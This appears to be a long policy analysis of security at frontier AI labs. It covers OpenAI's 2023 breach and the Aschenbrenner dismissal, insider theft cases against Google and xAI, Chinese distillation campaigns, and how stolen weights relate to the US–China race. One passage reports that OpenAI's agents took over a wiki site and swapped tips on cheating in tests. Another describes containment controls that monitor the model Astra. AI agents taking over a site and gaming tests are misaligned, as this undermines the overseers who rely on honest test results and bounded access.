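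Either Aschenbrenner was talking about a different incident, or somebody has the order of events wrong. Patel's transcript once linked to a news item here, but according to a footnote now in the transcript, that was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote doesn't identify the right one. If there was a different incident, the company's statement does not answer him, because Bourgeois was responding to the newspaper's account. Outsiders also cannot judge how alarming that incident was, which matters for deciding whether he was right to go over his managers' heads.

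The intrusion is informative even if it had nothing to do with the memo. The hacker took research secrets, which Aschenbrenner thought needed protection sooner than weights did. He wrote in Situational Awareness that labs should have begun guarding them "yesterday". Executives did not tell the FBI because they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to any foreign state. They may have been right, but intelligence services often work through people who look like private individuals, and the FBI was better placed than an AI company to check. Telling the FBI would have been easy compared with most security measures. The decision suggests that in 2023 OpenAI's leaders did not see themselves as a likely target for spies.

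OpenAI told Fox Business (*Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*) that it had found and fixed the flaw behind the breach, and its head of security, Matt Knight, said the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. Some employees were unconvinced. News of the breach made them fear that China could steal technology that might one day endanger the United States, and it exposed disagreements within the company about the risks of AI.

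### What the case would show

If Aschenbrenner's account is right in every detail, OpenAI's leaders privately called his warning about foreign theft helpful but punished him for sharing it with the board. That would mean they cared more about managing the board than about closing the security gap, not that they doubted the power of what they were building. Aschenbrenner himself told Patel that OpenAI really believed it was building AGI, and cited a report that Altman wanted to raise $7 trillion for chips, which would make sense only for someone who believed that. He said people were upset that the company did not act on what followed from this belief. Leaders told him that security was their top priority, but they put something else first whenever it required serious resources or a trade-off.

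On this account, the argument that weak security shows disbelief in the danger has a weak final premise, that a leader who believed the danger was real would pay for protection. People could also honestly disagree about timing. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model in 2023, and Aschenbrenner himself thought its theft would matter little. A leader could share Aschenbrenner's fears about later models and still have found his memo premature, but would need to answer his point that good security takes years to build.

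If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissal is almost no evidence of what its leaders feared, since strictly punishing leaks is part of what RAND recommends for protecting research secrets. The memo might still have been correct, whatever the reason for the dismissal. Outside experts' estimates from 2024 onwards are closer to his view than to the company's on whether a foreign service could have stolen its weights.

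The most likely version combines the two. Aschenbrenner admits that he sent a document outside the company, and OpenAI may sincerely have seen that as a breach. Employers commonly punish a second offence more heavily than a first, which is roughly what he says the company told him. Bourgeois's sentence could then be true in a narrow sense, because he was not fired for his concerns, but the warning he received for how he raised them contributed to his firing. Whether this counts as retaliation depends on whether the warning was fair, and the company has not publicly defended it.

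The mixed version would still have harmed security, because colleagues who learned that a memo to the board could count against them later would hesitate to write one. Leaders who hear fewer complaints know less about their company's weaknesses, and may then spend too little on protection in good faith. The day after the interview appeared, according to Transformer, a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger protection for whistleblowers and said that many of them feared retaliation. Silence from other employees is therefore poor evidence that they thought security was good.

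### What other insiders said

Much of the other testimony comes through Gladstone AI, a consultancy run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. The State Department commissioned a report from it in November 2022, when it was a four-person firm, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people for the report, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and published it in March 2024. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* quotes the report's finding that technical staff at many labs privately judged their labs' defences inadequate against a sustained theft attempt by a sophisticated attacker. Jeremie Harris said that many of these people had considered going public and feared losing their influence over later decisions.

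The brothers went further in their 2025 study, for which they interviewed over 100 specialists. They wrote that insiders had told them during the earlier investigation that state attackers were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and that executives at some top labs had shut down researchers' calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably seeing everything. A former researcher said that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

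The claim about stolen weights is the most serious in this testimony and the least supported. Harris and Harris say that later events justified the insiders' concerns, and cite Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer who took trade secrets, and a stolen Microsoft key that gave access to government customers' data. These cases show that Chinese spies and thieves are active, but none of them involved the theft of a leading model's weights. An engineer who says that theft is routine may have seen evidence of it or may be repeating colleagues' assumptions, and the joke about the Chinese lab is plainly an assumption. Reports of rejected requests deserve more trust, because a researcher would know first-hand whether a manager had turned down a proposal.

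Gladstone does not name the people or their labs, which protects its sources but means nobody can check whether a complaint concerns a leading developer or a careless one. The firm also advises the government, and in 2025 it was arguing for much deeper government involvement in securing AI research. The State Department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work did not represent the government's views and was one source among many. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. Some of the behavior Gladstone described, such as staff taking their work laptops to a nearby Starbucks, is mundane enough to be believable without a named source.

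The insiders don't agree on why leaders tolerated weak security. Harris and Harris think that most executives underestimate how effective state espionage can be. In a footnote, they quote a former OpenAI researcher who disputed this explanation for OpenAI's leaders: "It's that they don't care." He guessed that the leaders knew China had probably got in, expected a light penalty at worst, and feared that better security would make them lose the race to AGI and the power that came with winning it. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. His guess is harsher than Aschenbrenner's account, but both men thought that OpenAI's leaders understood what their technology might become.

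### How OpenAI tightened its security

In May 2024, soon after the dismissal, OpenAI set up a board committee on safety and security, with Altman among its members. In June it gave a board seat to Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and would be unlikely to dismiss fear of Chinese spying as unconstructive.

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported a larger security overhaul at OpenAI, citing several unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. It vetted staff more closely and adopted information tenting, which limits who may work on a sensitive project or discuss it in shared spaces. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds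 that the company put fingerprint scanners on its offices and moved proprietary technology to computers with no outside connection. Futurism noted that it also strengthened the physical protection of its data centres and expanded its cybersecurity staff.

These measures resemble several that RAND recommends, and some directly address Aschenbrenner's complaint about secrets. They suggest that he was right to see a security gap in 2023, or at least that OpenAI later saw one. They are weaker evidence that its leaders feared a catastrophe. A competitor's success sped up the changes, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) linked that success to the allegation that DeepSeek had trained its model on ChatGPT's output. Fingerprint scanners do not prevent this kind of training, known as distillation, but OpenAI seems to have taken the episode as a reminder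 that others wanted its work. A company with purely commercial worries would have reacted in much the same way.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced new security protocols when it paused some of its training in August 2026 after the Hugging Face attack. Rep. Lieu's office published an excerpt that lists isolated testing environments and monitoring of Astra for risky actions wherever it works as an agent, including in training. OpenAI designed these controls mainly to contain its own models, although an isolated environment also makes theft harder.

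The dismissal of one researcher in 2024 is a poor guide to how OpenAI treats security complaints in 2026, because the company has since changed its board and its rules. Its models are also now dangerous enough that a leader who once thought a memo about weak security premature might welcome it. There is little recent evidence about how OpenAI treats staff who want to speak out. In September, Fortune (2026) reported a claim that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet after OpenAI's agents took over a wiki site and used it to swap tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured the employees, which leaves open whether its executives did.

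## What do insider theft cases show?

Insider theft cases are easier to check than anonymous complaints about weak security, because prosecutors have to prove what an employee took and how, and a company that sues has to explain how it protected the material. The best-documented case is the US prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied confidential documents from Google while he was looking for work in China and then starting a company there. A jury convicted him, and the judge let half the counts stand. In the other main case, xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li and then OpenAI, the rival he had agreed to join. Most of what outsiders know about Li comes from xAI's allegations.

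### Linwei Ding's uploads

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and wrote software that helped its data centres run AI work on graphics chips. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to read confidential material about the data centres' hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models it supported, so he did not need to hack anything to see this material.

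Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Ding copied text from internal files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. He did this from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

The stolen trade secrets fell into seven categories, which covered the chips Google designs for AI, its machines built around graphics chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. None of the seven consisted of model weights. The government's count of the files grew from more than 500 in the US Department of Justice's first account in March 2024 to 1,255 documents (an estimated 14,000 pages) in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s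 AI secrets case*. Most were confidential but not trade secrets. At trial, prosecutors classed only 105 documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

Less than a month after the first upload, a young Chinese company called Rongshu emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. He spent five months in China starting in October 2022 and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either company.

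On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time from China and to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days, and an investigator questioned him. Ding said he wanted the files as a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old.

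Google already had the evidence in its records, but nobody had recognised it. A full search of Ding's history on 8 December, when he first came under suspicion, would probably have found the earlier files. The delay may have mattered because, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. His resignation email is dated 26 December, which would place the download after the interview.

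Ding had also asked a colleague to scan his office badge while he was in China. Google's systems raised an alert when a badge scan and a login came from different places, so the scans could have exposed him, but the indictment does not mention such an alert. On the day Google found the uploads, it reviewed camera footage and discovered the scans. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

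### A theft without a proven state

American law distinguishes theft of trade secrets from economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each. The Justice Department called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, less than seven months after the verdict, because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's late 2023 application to a state-backed talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with state-controlled bodies. But the theft they put to the jury ended in the spring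 of that year, and Chhabria said at a hearing that it was very hard to infer what Ding wanted in April from what he did in September or October. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison for Ding, a former Google engineer, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, while his lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The usual range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low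 for a "systematic, brazen effort", as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The ruling makes the case weaker evidence that states are already using insiders to steal from AI companies. China's government might still have obtained the secrets from a company based in China, whatever Ding intended. His lawyers told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them.

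Other American cases have involved the technology around AI. The US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* describes Anthony Levandowski's theft of secrets from Google's self-driving car programme. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts in a plea agreement, so the other 32 remained allegations. In another US Department of Justice case, an engineer named Gong was sentenced to nearly four years for stealing secrets about high-performance chips that convert analogue signals to digital ones. He too had applied to Chinese talent programmes, and he had stressed the chips' use in radar and missile navigation. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions recent Chinese cases involving Nvidia and Super Micro, but these are export control cases about smuggling or exporting hardware and offer little evidence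 of how companies guard their secrets.

### xAI, its engineer and its rival

The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* reports that Li was one of xAI's first 20 employees and had broad access to its most sensitive technology. xAI alleges that he copied confidential data to personal devices on 25 July 2025. He had sold about $7 million of company shares and resigned three days after the sale. xAI says that when it confronted him, he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. That account comes from xAI's complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarises. Such an admission would be strong evidence, but this description of it is xAI's own.

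xAI sued on 28 August, so it must have discovered the alleged copying within five weeks. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. The comparison flatters xAI a little, because a departing engineer with an offer from a direct competitor is an obvious person to check, and Ding resigned only about three days before Google found his earlier uploads.

In September xAI also sued OpenAI. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's summary of an amended complaint from that autumn, xAI alleged that Li had uploaded the entire source code of its Grok model to personal accounts. xAI also accused a second engineer, Fraiture, of using Apple's AirDrop to copy code for running models, and a senior finance executive of taking a data centre expansion plan. The secrets listed in the summary include Grok's architecture, training methods and safety tuning, but not its weights.

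xAI told the court that it restricted Grok's code to a small group, limited transfers to outside systems and watched for unusual downloads. If its allegations are true, at least one member of that small group copied the entire codebase anyway. Monitoring may then have helped xAI find out, but too late to stop the copy.

The judge in the case against Li found that xAI was likely to succeed and granted a temporary restraining order, but this preliminary ruling did not settle whether Li stole anything. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, and North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) quotes her remark that "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." She refused xAI a six-month pause to investigate, and in June she dismissed an amended version of the suit without letting xAI try again. By then, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats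 X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), xAI was relying on routine parts of hiring, such as asking a candidate about past projects.

These rulings don't establish whether Li and Fraiture took source code or whether OpenAI received it. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Lin was working from that assumption when she wrote, as Daily Journal reports, that Li and Fraiture had moved source code to personal devices without any sign that OpenAI told them to. xAI argued that it could get evidence of OpenAI's role only through discovery, when each side must hand over documents, but the case never reached that stage. Even then, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out, xAI would have struggled to prove that OpenAI used the secrets.

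### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

No publicly known insider case involves the weights of a frontier model. The few known leaks of weights happened differently. In the 2023 Llama leak, someone posted Meta's model online about a week after its announcement. In January 2024, an unfinished-looking model appeared on Hugging Face, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old version of a Mistral model.

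In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, and neither model was among the most capable at the time. The leaks show that each organisation with a copy adds people who might leak it.

One reason for the absence of weight thefts may be that weights are harder to carry away than documents. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes a page, Ding's 14,000 pages would come to 1.4 gigabytes, about a 700th of a one-terabyte model. Spread over a year, they would fit within the gigabyte a month that RAND gave as an example of a limit for researchers who work with weights. A limit that would not have stopped Ding could therefore stop an engineer from taking a weight file, so his success does not show that Google's weights were exposed.

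What thieves take also depends on their motives. An engineer who wants a better job or a start-up can use chip designs, code and training methods. A rival developer already has strong models, and using a competitor's weights would expose it to a ruinous lawsuit. Those with most to gain from stolen weights are states without an equally good model, and criminals or extremists who want a model without safeguards. Few of these groups would be defendants in a California civil court.

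### Do the cases show carelessness or care?

There is evidence that Google handled Ding carelessly. He moved documents out for nearly a year, and when Google questioned him about one set of uploads, it apparently took his word about the rest. His lawyers also argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled its confidential material incoherently. Prosecutors replied in effect that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose jobs related to them. Both claims could be true, since the trade secrets were a small part of what Ding took.

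However, Google kept records detailed enough to reconstruct uploads from the year before, and it caught the December upload within days. It also reported the theft to law enforcement, and did so quickly, according to the company statement quoted in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. A company indifferent to its secrets might have accepted the resignation and avoided an embarrassing trial. xAI acted within weeks against one of its earliest engineers.

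The legal definition of a trade secret complicates both readings. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the information, so prosecutors and companies have a reason to describe the controls generously, and defendants have a reason to criticize them. The jury that convicted Ding of theft accepted that Google's measures were reasonable. That is a much lower standard than stopping a disloyal engineer, which RAND expects at SL3, because a company can take reasonable precautions and still lose its secrets. The law also doesn't require an account of what the company fixed later. The indictment describes the controls Google had at the time but no later changes, and the summary of xAI's complaint doesn't mention what xAI changed either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these documents whether either company learned from its loss.

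Google seems to have had good ordinary security but not to have prepared for a patient insider. This is weak evidence about what its leaders believed, because the uploads began six months before the release of ChatGPT and concerned chips. An executive could have regarded chips as a commercial matter even while fearing what future models might do.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Outsiders learn of a theft only if the company notices it and somebody makes it public. In a hypothetical example, one developer suffers 20 thefts, notices two and discloses one, while another suffers two, notices both and discloses one. Each has one known case, although the first had ten times as many thefts. Ranking developers by their court cases is unsafe for the same reason. A company that improves its monitoring may acquire a worse reputation because it finds thefts it would previously have missed.

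Companies have reasons to keep insider theft quiet. If a case becomes public, customers and investors learn that secrets got out, and if it goes to trial, defence lawyers can attack the company's security in open court. OpenAI kept the 2023 break-in at its staff forum from the public for more than a year. If the hacker had been an employee who settled privately with the company, the public might never have heard of it.

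The thieves who are caught are also unlikely to be typical. Google searched Ding's history because he had promoted his company at a public conference. The Wire China quotes Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, as saying that Ding "went on a marketing spree". An intelligence service would tell its recruit not to do this. Skilled thefts would be missing from the court record whether they were common or rare, so the record cannot show whether states regularly steal leading models' weights, as insiders claimed to Gladstone AI.

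Cases also take years to become public. Ding's first upload came 22 months before his indictment and 44 months before the verdict. If a similar case began at a leading developer in mid-2026, the verdict might come in 2030. The public record in 2026 is therefore mostly evidence about security several years earlier, when models were weaker and fewer people thought them worth stealing.

### What a lawsuit protects

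A company can bring a trade secrets suit to limit a commercial loss, seeking money or an order that stops a former employee or a rival from using what the company claims to own. xAI's complaint against Li emphasised the race to dominate AI and the value of the technology, and the rival xAI feared was OpenAI. If Li had given Grok's code to OpenAI, xAI might have lost an advantage worth billions of dollars, but the risk of catastrophe would have barely changed, because OpenAI already had comparable models and its own safeguards. Even a company whose leader thought AI harmless would have had good reason to sue.

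The lawsuits by Musk's company therefore neither support nor contradict his estimate of up to a 20% risk of catastrophe. A leader who fears misuse can also protect a business, and the restraining order against Li may incidentally have kept the code from spreading further. But lawsuits do not stop the thieves who should worry such a leader most, such as foreign intelligence officers, who will not obey a Californian judge.

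A criminal referral such as Google's is slightly better evidence of concern for the public. The company gives up control of the case, its witnesses face hostile questions, and other firms share most of the benefit, which is deterrence. Still, Google had an interest in stopping a former engineer from rebuilding its supercomputer, and it was the Justice Department that presented the theft as a threat to national security. Restricting access before a theft is better evidence, because the company accepts the burden without having a culprit to pursue. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it cut the number of people and accounts with standing access to its weights.

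## Do arguments about racing China fit the state of security?

Leaders of American AI companies often argue that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI. That gives them a reason to guard their weights even if they expect no catastrophe, because a Chinese intelligence service that stole the best American model would wipe out much of the lead at once. Yet in the December 2026 ratings, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic scored above SL3, a level that gives little assurance against theft by a state. Unless the executives have reasons to think that theft would damage the lead less than it seems, their conduct fits badly with their argument.

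### The argument as executives make it

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of leading American models at lower cost. Amodei responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made limits on selling advanced chips to China "even more existentially important". In February he told the podcast ChinaTalk that whether DeepSeek kept up would depend on how many chips it could get. In January 2026 he compared the American decision to let Nvidia make AI chips for China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, so the remark carried some risk for his company.

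Anthropic makes the fullest version of the argument in *2028*, a paper published in May 2026. It expects AI to become powerful enough to change the military balance and to let governments repress people without relying on human enforcers. It argues that China has talented researchers but too few advanced chips, and that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones by smuggling chips, using chips in foreign data centres and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped this. It also argues that a close race would be less safe, because companies would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments would be reluctant to regulate them.

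A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. He also calls for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, so he is not asking for speed regardless of risk.

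OpenAI makes a similar case. In a July 2024 article for the Washington Post, Sam Altman argued that a democratic vision of AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one. He first asked for better security, including protection against hackers who want to steal model weights. In February 2026 OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". According to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models.

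Amodei has called for stronger security too. In his June essay he says that developers of advanced models "must have strong security standards that protect their model weights" and should work with the government against major attackers. But he says this in a section on public safety. His section on competition with China discusses chips and alliances, but not the theft of weights. In July he described his worries about powerful AI in the wrong hands, and according to TweakTown his three remedies were limits on chips for China, a crackdown on distillation and compulsory safety testing.

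In its May paper, Anthropic also leaves weight theft out of its account of how Chinese laboratories keep up and out of its recommendations, although it notes there that the Chinese government hacks major corporations. The company names two channels, illicit access to chips and illicit access to models, and recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI.

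### A lead that a thief can copy

Chip controls make it harder for China to train a good model. A spy who copies the weights gets the trained model without needing the chips to train it. Someone who thinks a lead in AI will decide the military balance should therefore rank weight security near the top, close to chip controls and arguably above a crackdown on distillation, which copies only some of a model's abilities.

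Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and chains them into attacks. But a theft soon after training would have given the Chinese government the same system almost as early as the Americans had it. Delaying theft by a year preserves a year of the lead, so an executive who believes in the race has little reason to accept the view that theft is inevitable and developers may as well publish their weights.

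Anthropic openly ranks chips first. Testifying for the company in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to chips and chip-making tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. A sceptic will notice that chip controls reduce chip makers' sales and a ban on distillation hurts rivals, while weight security takes the developer's own money and research time. An executive who cared little about the race might still ask for chip controls and a distillation ban because they suited his company.

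Anthropic has done things that don't fit this cynical reading. Chhabra testified that in September 2025 it barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms from restricted regions such as China, which meant turning away business. Anthropic had already begun the drive that moved about 150 engineers to security and related work when its May paper appeared. Amodei's proposed standards for weight security would also bind Anthropic. It makes sense that a paper for policymakers focuses on what governments can do, but this excuse is only partly convincing. Governments could do a good deal about weight theft, such as giving companies the classified threat assessments that Rosen wants them to have.

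### The evidence of copying

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. Moonshot alone allegedly drew on 18 American models. The agencies thought that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. They recommended three steps to developers, none of which would stop someone from stealing the weights: detect and block the campaigns, change how models respond to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with other companies (Defense One, *China is trying to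 steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which at its peak sent nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and the Chinese embassy had dismissed an earlier White House accusation as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in April. But the agencies and Anthropic largely name the same firms, and Anthropic can count the requests that reach its systems.

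On 30 September Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for details of their defences. Khanna warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity and that theft by China could erase the American lead with a click, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

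Reuters also noted that few thefts of weights are known. Others may have gone unnoticed, but the Chinese companies behind the distillation campaigns probably did not have the weights of the models they were distilling. They went to great trouble to recover the full reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which Anthropic tries to hide from customers. One of them tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. A company that held Claude's weights could have read that reasoning on its own machines.

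That inference applies to companies but not to the Chinese state. An intelligence service that had stolen a model might keep it from Alibaba, because any engineer who knew about it could expose the operation. The inference also doesn't apply to models that no outsider can query.

### Could China run what it stole?

Anthropic's emphasis on chips suggests an answer to the objection, that stolen weights are of limited use to a country that can't run them at scale. The best evidence is a set of comments that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, made to investors, which leaked in July 2026. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all Chinese AI companies, so his project alone would have used more than a quarter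 of them. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

But Liang was describing what it takes to train a model, and a thief skips the training, so the shortage makes theft more attractive. If one copy of a stolen model occupied 100 chips, the 16,000 that Huawei could offer DeepSeek would run 160 copies at once. That is far too few to supply a country's businesses but plenty for a military hacking unit.

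The thief could also shrink the model. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. The thief could do the same with stolen weights, and the developer couldn't stop it by closing accounts. Chinese companies have experience making efficient models. A House committee report in April, quoted in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, found that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had favoured "lightweight, compute-efficient models".

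The shortage matters most for automating AI research, which would use a great many copies of a model. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times the effective computing power that DeepSeek has in total. A Chinese laboratory with the same model and an eighth of the computing power would make much slower progress.

This reply also depends on the chip controls working, and Anthropic doesn't trust them. In its May paper, it cites criminal charges over $2.5 billion worth of servers diverted to China, and a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in south-east Asia. Transformer reports that, according to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, Moonshot almost certainly trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that it smuggled in or used remotely in Thailand. If Chinese laboratories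 can get enough chips to stay close to the frontier, they can get enough to run a stolen model. An executive who complains about smuggling therefore has a weaker case for using the chip shortage to excuse poor weight security.

The shortage of computing power hardly helps against a model that is dangerous even when run on a small scale. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic describes a user who drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour with Claude Opus 5. The project was dual-use science aimed at weakening a virus, and Anthropic says such cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Still, the case suggests that serious biological work can take little computing power. Anthropic could find it because the user worked on Anthropic's systems, whereas a thief would run the model on other systems.

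### Is distillation the easier route?

China may have less reason to risk stealing weights if its companies can copy much of what they want by querying models. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. That may be an overstatement, since Transformer notes that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability comes from distillation rather than its developers' ingenuity.

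Distillation may cost as much as theft. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would have cost about $7.5 million at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens. RAND puts the budget for a standard state operation against a developer at up to $10 million. Distillers who use stolen credit cards pay less, but they still have to train a model on the answers. The lower risk is probably a bigger attraction than the price. Distillers risk closed accounts and perhaps sanctions, while spies who break into a laboratory risk arrest and a diplomatic crisis.

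Distillation works only on a model that the copier can query. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. When a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, stealing the weights may be the only practical way to copy it. Better defences push distillers elsewhere even among models on sale. Z.AI, which Anthropic calls Zhipu, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Anthropic expects better defences against distillation to make weights a more tempting target too. So an executive can reasonably treat distillation as the more urgent problem for models on sale, but not for the models that would do most for a military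 lead.

Distillation adds to the problem when a model is dangerous on a small scale. Anthropic's own research found that distilling a frontier model can help another model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The distilled model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. A developer worried about this has to stop both distillation and theft, since a thief would get the complete original.

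### How long does a stolen model stay useful?

In a race, how a stolen model compares with what the thief could build alone matters more than how far it falls behind its developer's newer models. Suppose China's own models trail American ones by *L* months, and spies get each new American model *s* months after its developer finishes it. For about *L* − *s* months, the stolen model is then better than anything China has built. If spies get the model three months after it is finished, this advantage lasts three months if China trails by six months, and 15 months if it trails by 18.

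The reply is therefore fairly good now, while Anthropic estimates the American lead at several months or somewhat more. It gets weaker if the policies that executives recommend succeed, because a longer lead gives a thief more to gain. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei as expecting the critical period for building the most powerful AI to fall within the next several years, so 15 months could be a large part of that period. Spies may also stay inside a network, as the SolarWinds intruders did for 14 months. If they steal each new model, China trails by only *s* months for as long as their access lasts.

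Some dangerous uses of a stolen model don't depend on being ahead. The National Security Agency warned in December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). If a stolen model helped break the encryption, the thief could read the old files even after American developers had built better models. Hacking skills lose value faster, because defenders can use the original model to fix the flaws that a thief would exploit. Anthropic says that with Mythos Preview, Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Help with a biological weapon would stay useful longer, since a new vaccine takes far more time to reach people than a software update.

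### What the thief still has to learn

Weights alone don't reveal everything about how to train the next model. A country that steals one model but understands little about its training would catch up briefly and then fall behind again. This reply is sound for ordinary products, provided the developer has also protected its research secrets.

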